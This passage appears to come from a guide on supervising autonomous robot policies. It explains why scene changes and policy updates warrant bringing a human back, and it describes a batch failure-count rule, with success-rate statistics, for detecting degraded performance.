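Permission to act alone applies to one policy in one kind of setting. A change in either is a reason to bring the person back, even if the robot has been doing well.

Small changes to a scene can greatly affect a robot's performance. When Vincent and colleagues added another red object to the ice-pouring scene, the robot succeeded in only 4 of 50 attempts. It often moved towards the right cup and then failed to grasp it. The researchers had expected this change to cause trouble, but such effects are not always easy to predict by intuition. In their simulations, changing the colour of a can greatly reduced one policy's performance, while changing the colour of a cube hardly affected another policy.

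A short supervised test will catch a collapse like this. When Snyder and colleagues changed the towel and mug in a spill-cleaning task, success fell from 80% to 28%, and STEP detected the difference within 8 to 13 trials in each setting. The carrot results show that a 9-point fall can go undetected after 100 trials. Whether to look for such a small change depends on how serious the extra failures would be.

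Some changes happen without anyone noticing, such as a camera slipping on its mount. A simple safeguard is to count failures in batches of 20 attempts and bring the person back after three or more. For a robot that normally succeeds 95% of the time:

| Current success rate | Chance that a batch brings the person back |
|---|---|
| 95% (nothing has changed) | 8% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 70% | 96% |

The rule reacts quickly to a serious problem and slowly to a mild one, and it calls the person back unnecessarily about once in 13 batches. Because it relies on a record of which attempts failed, somebody must keep checking at least a sample of the results after the robot starts working alone.

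The same caution applies to policy updates, because more training doesn't always help. RECAP's box-assembly policy slowed down after its first update, so an owner who installed that update without testing it would have lost output. The old policy can stay in use until the new one has passed its own test.

Alarm levels and thresholds for requesting help also need updating, because they are based on how the old policy behaved. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues recalibrate their system after each round of learning.

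The person can return without starting demonstrations again, by supervising the robot and stepping in only to prevent damage. To use these attempts as a test, the trainer should count every takeover as a failure. Some of the interrupted attempts would have succeeded anyway, so the result will tend to understate what the robot can do alone, which is safer than overstating it.
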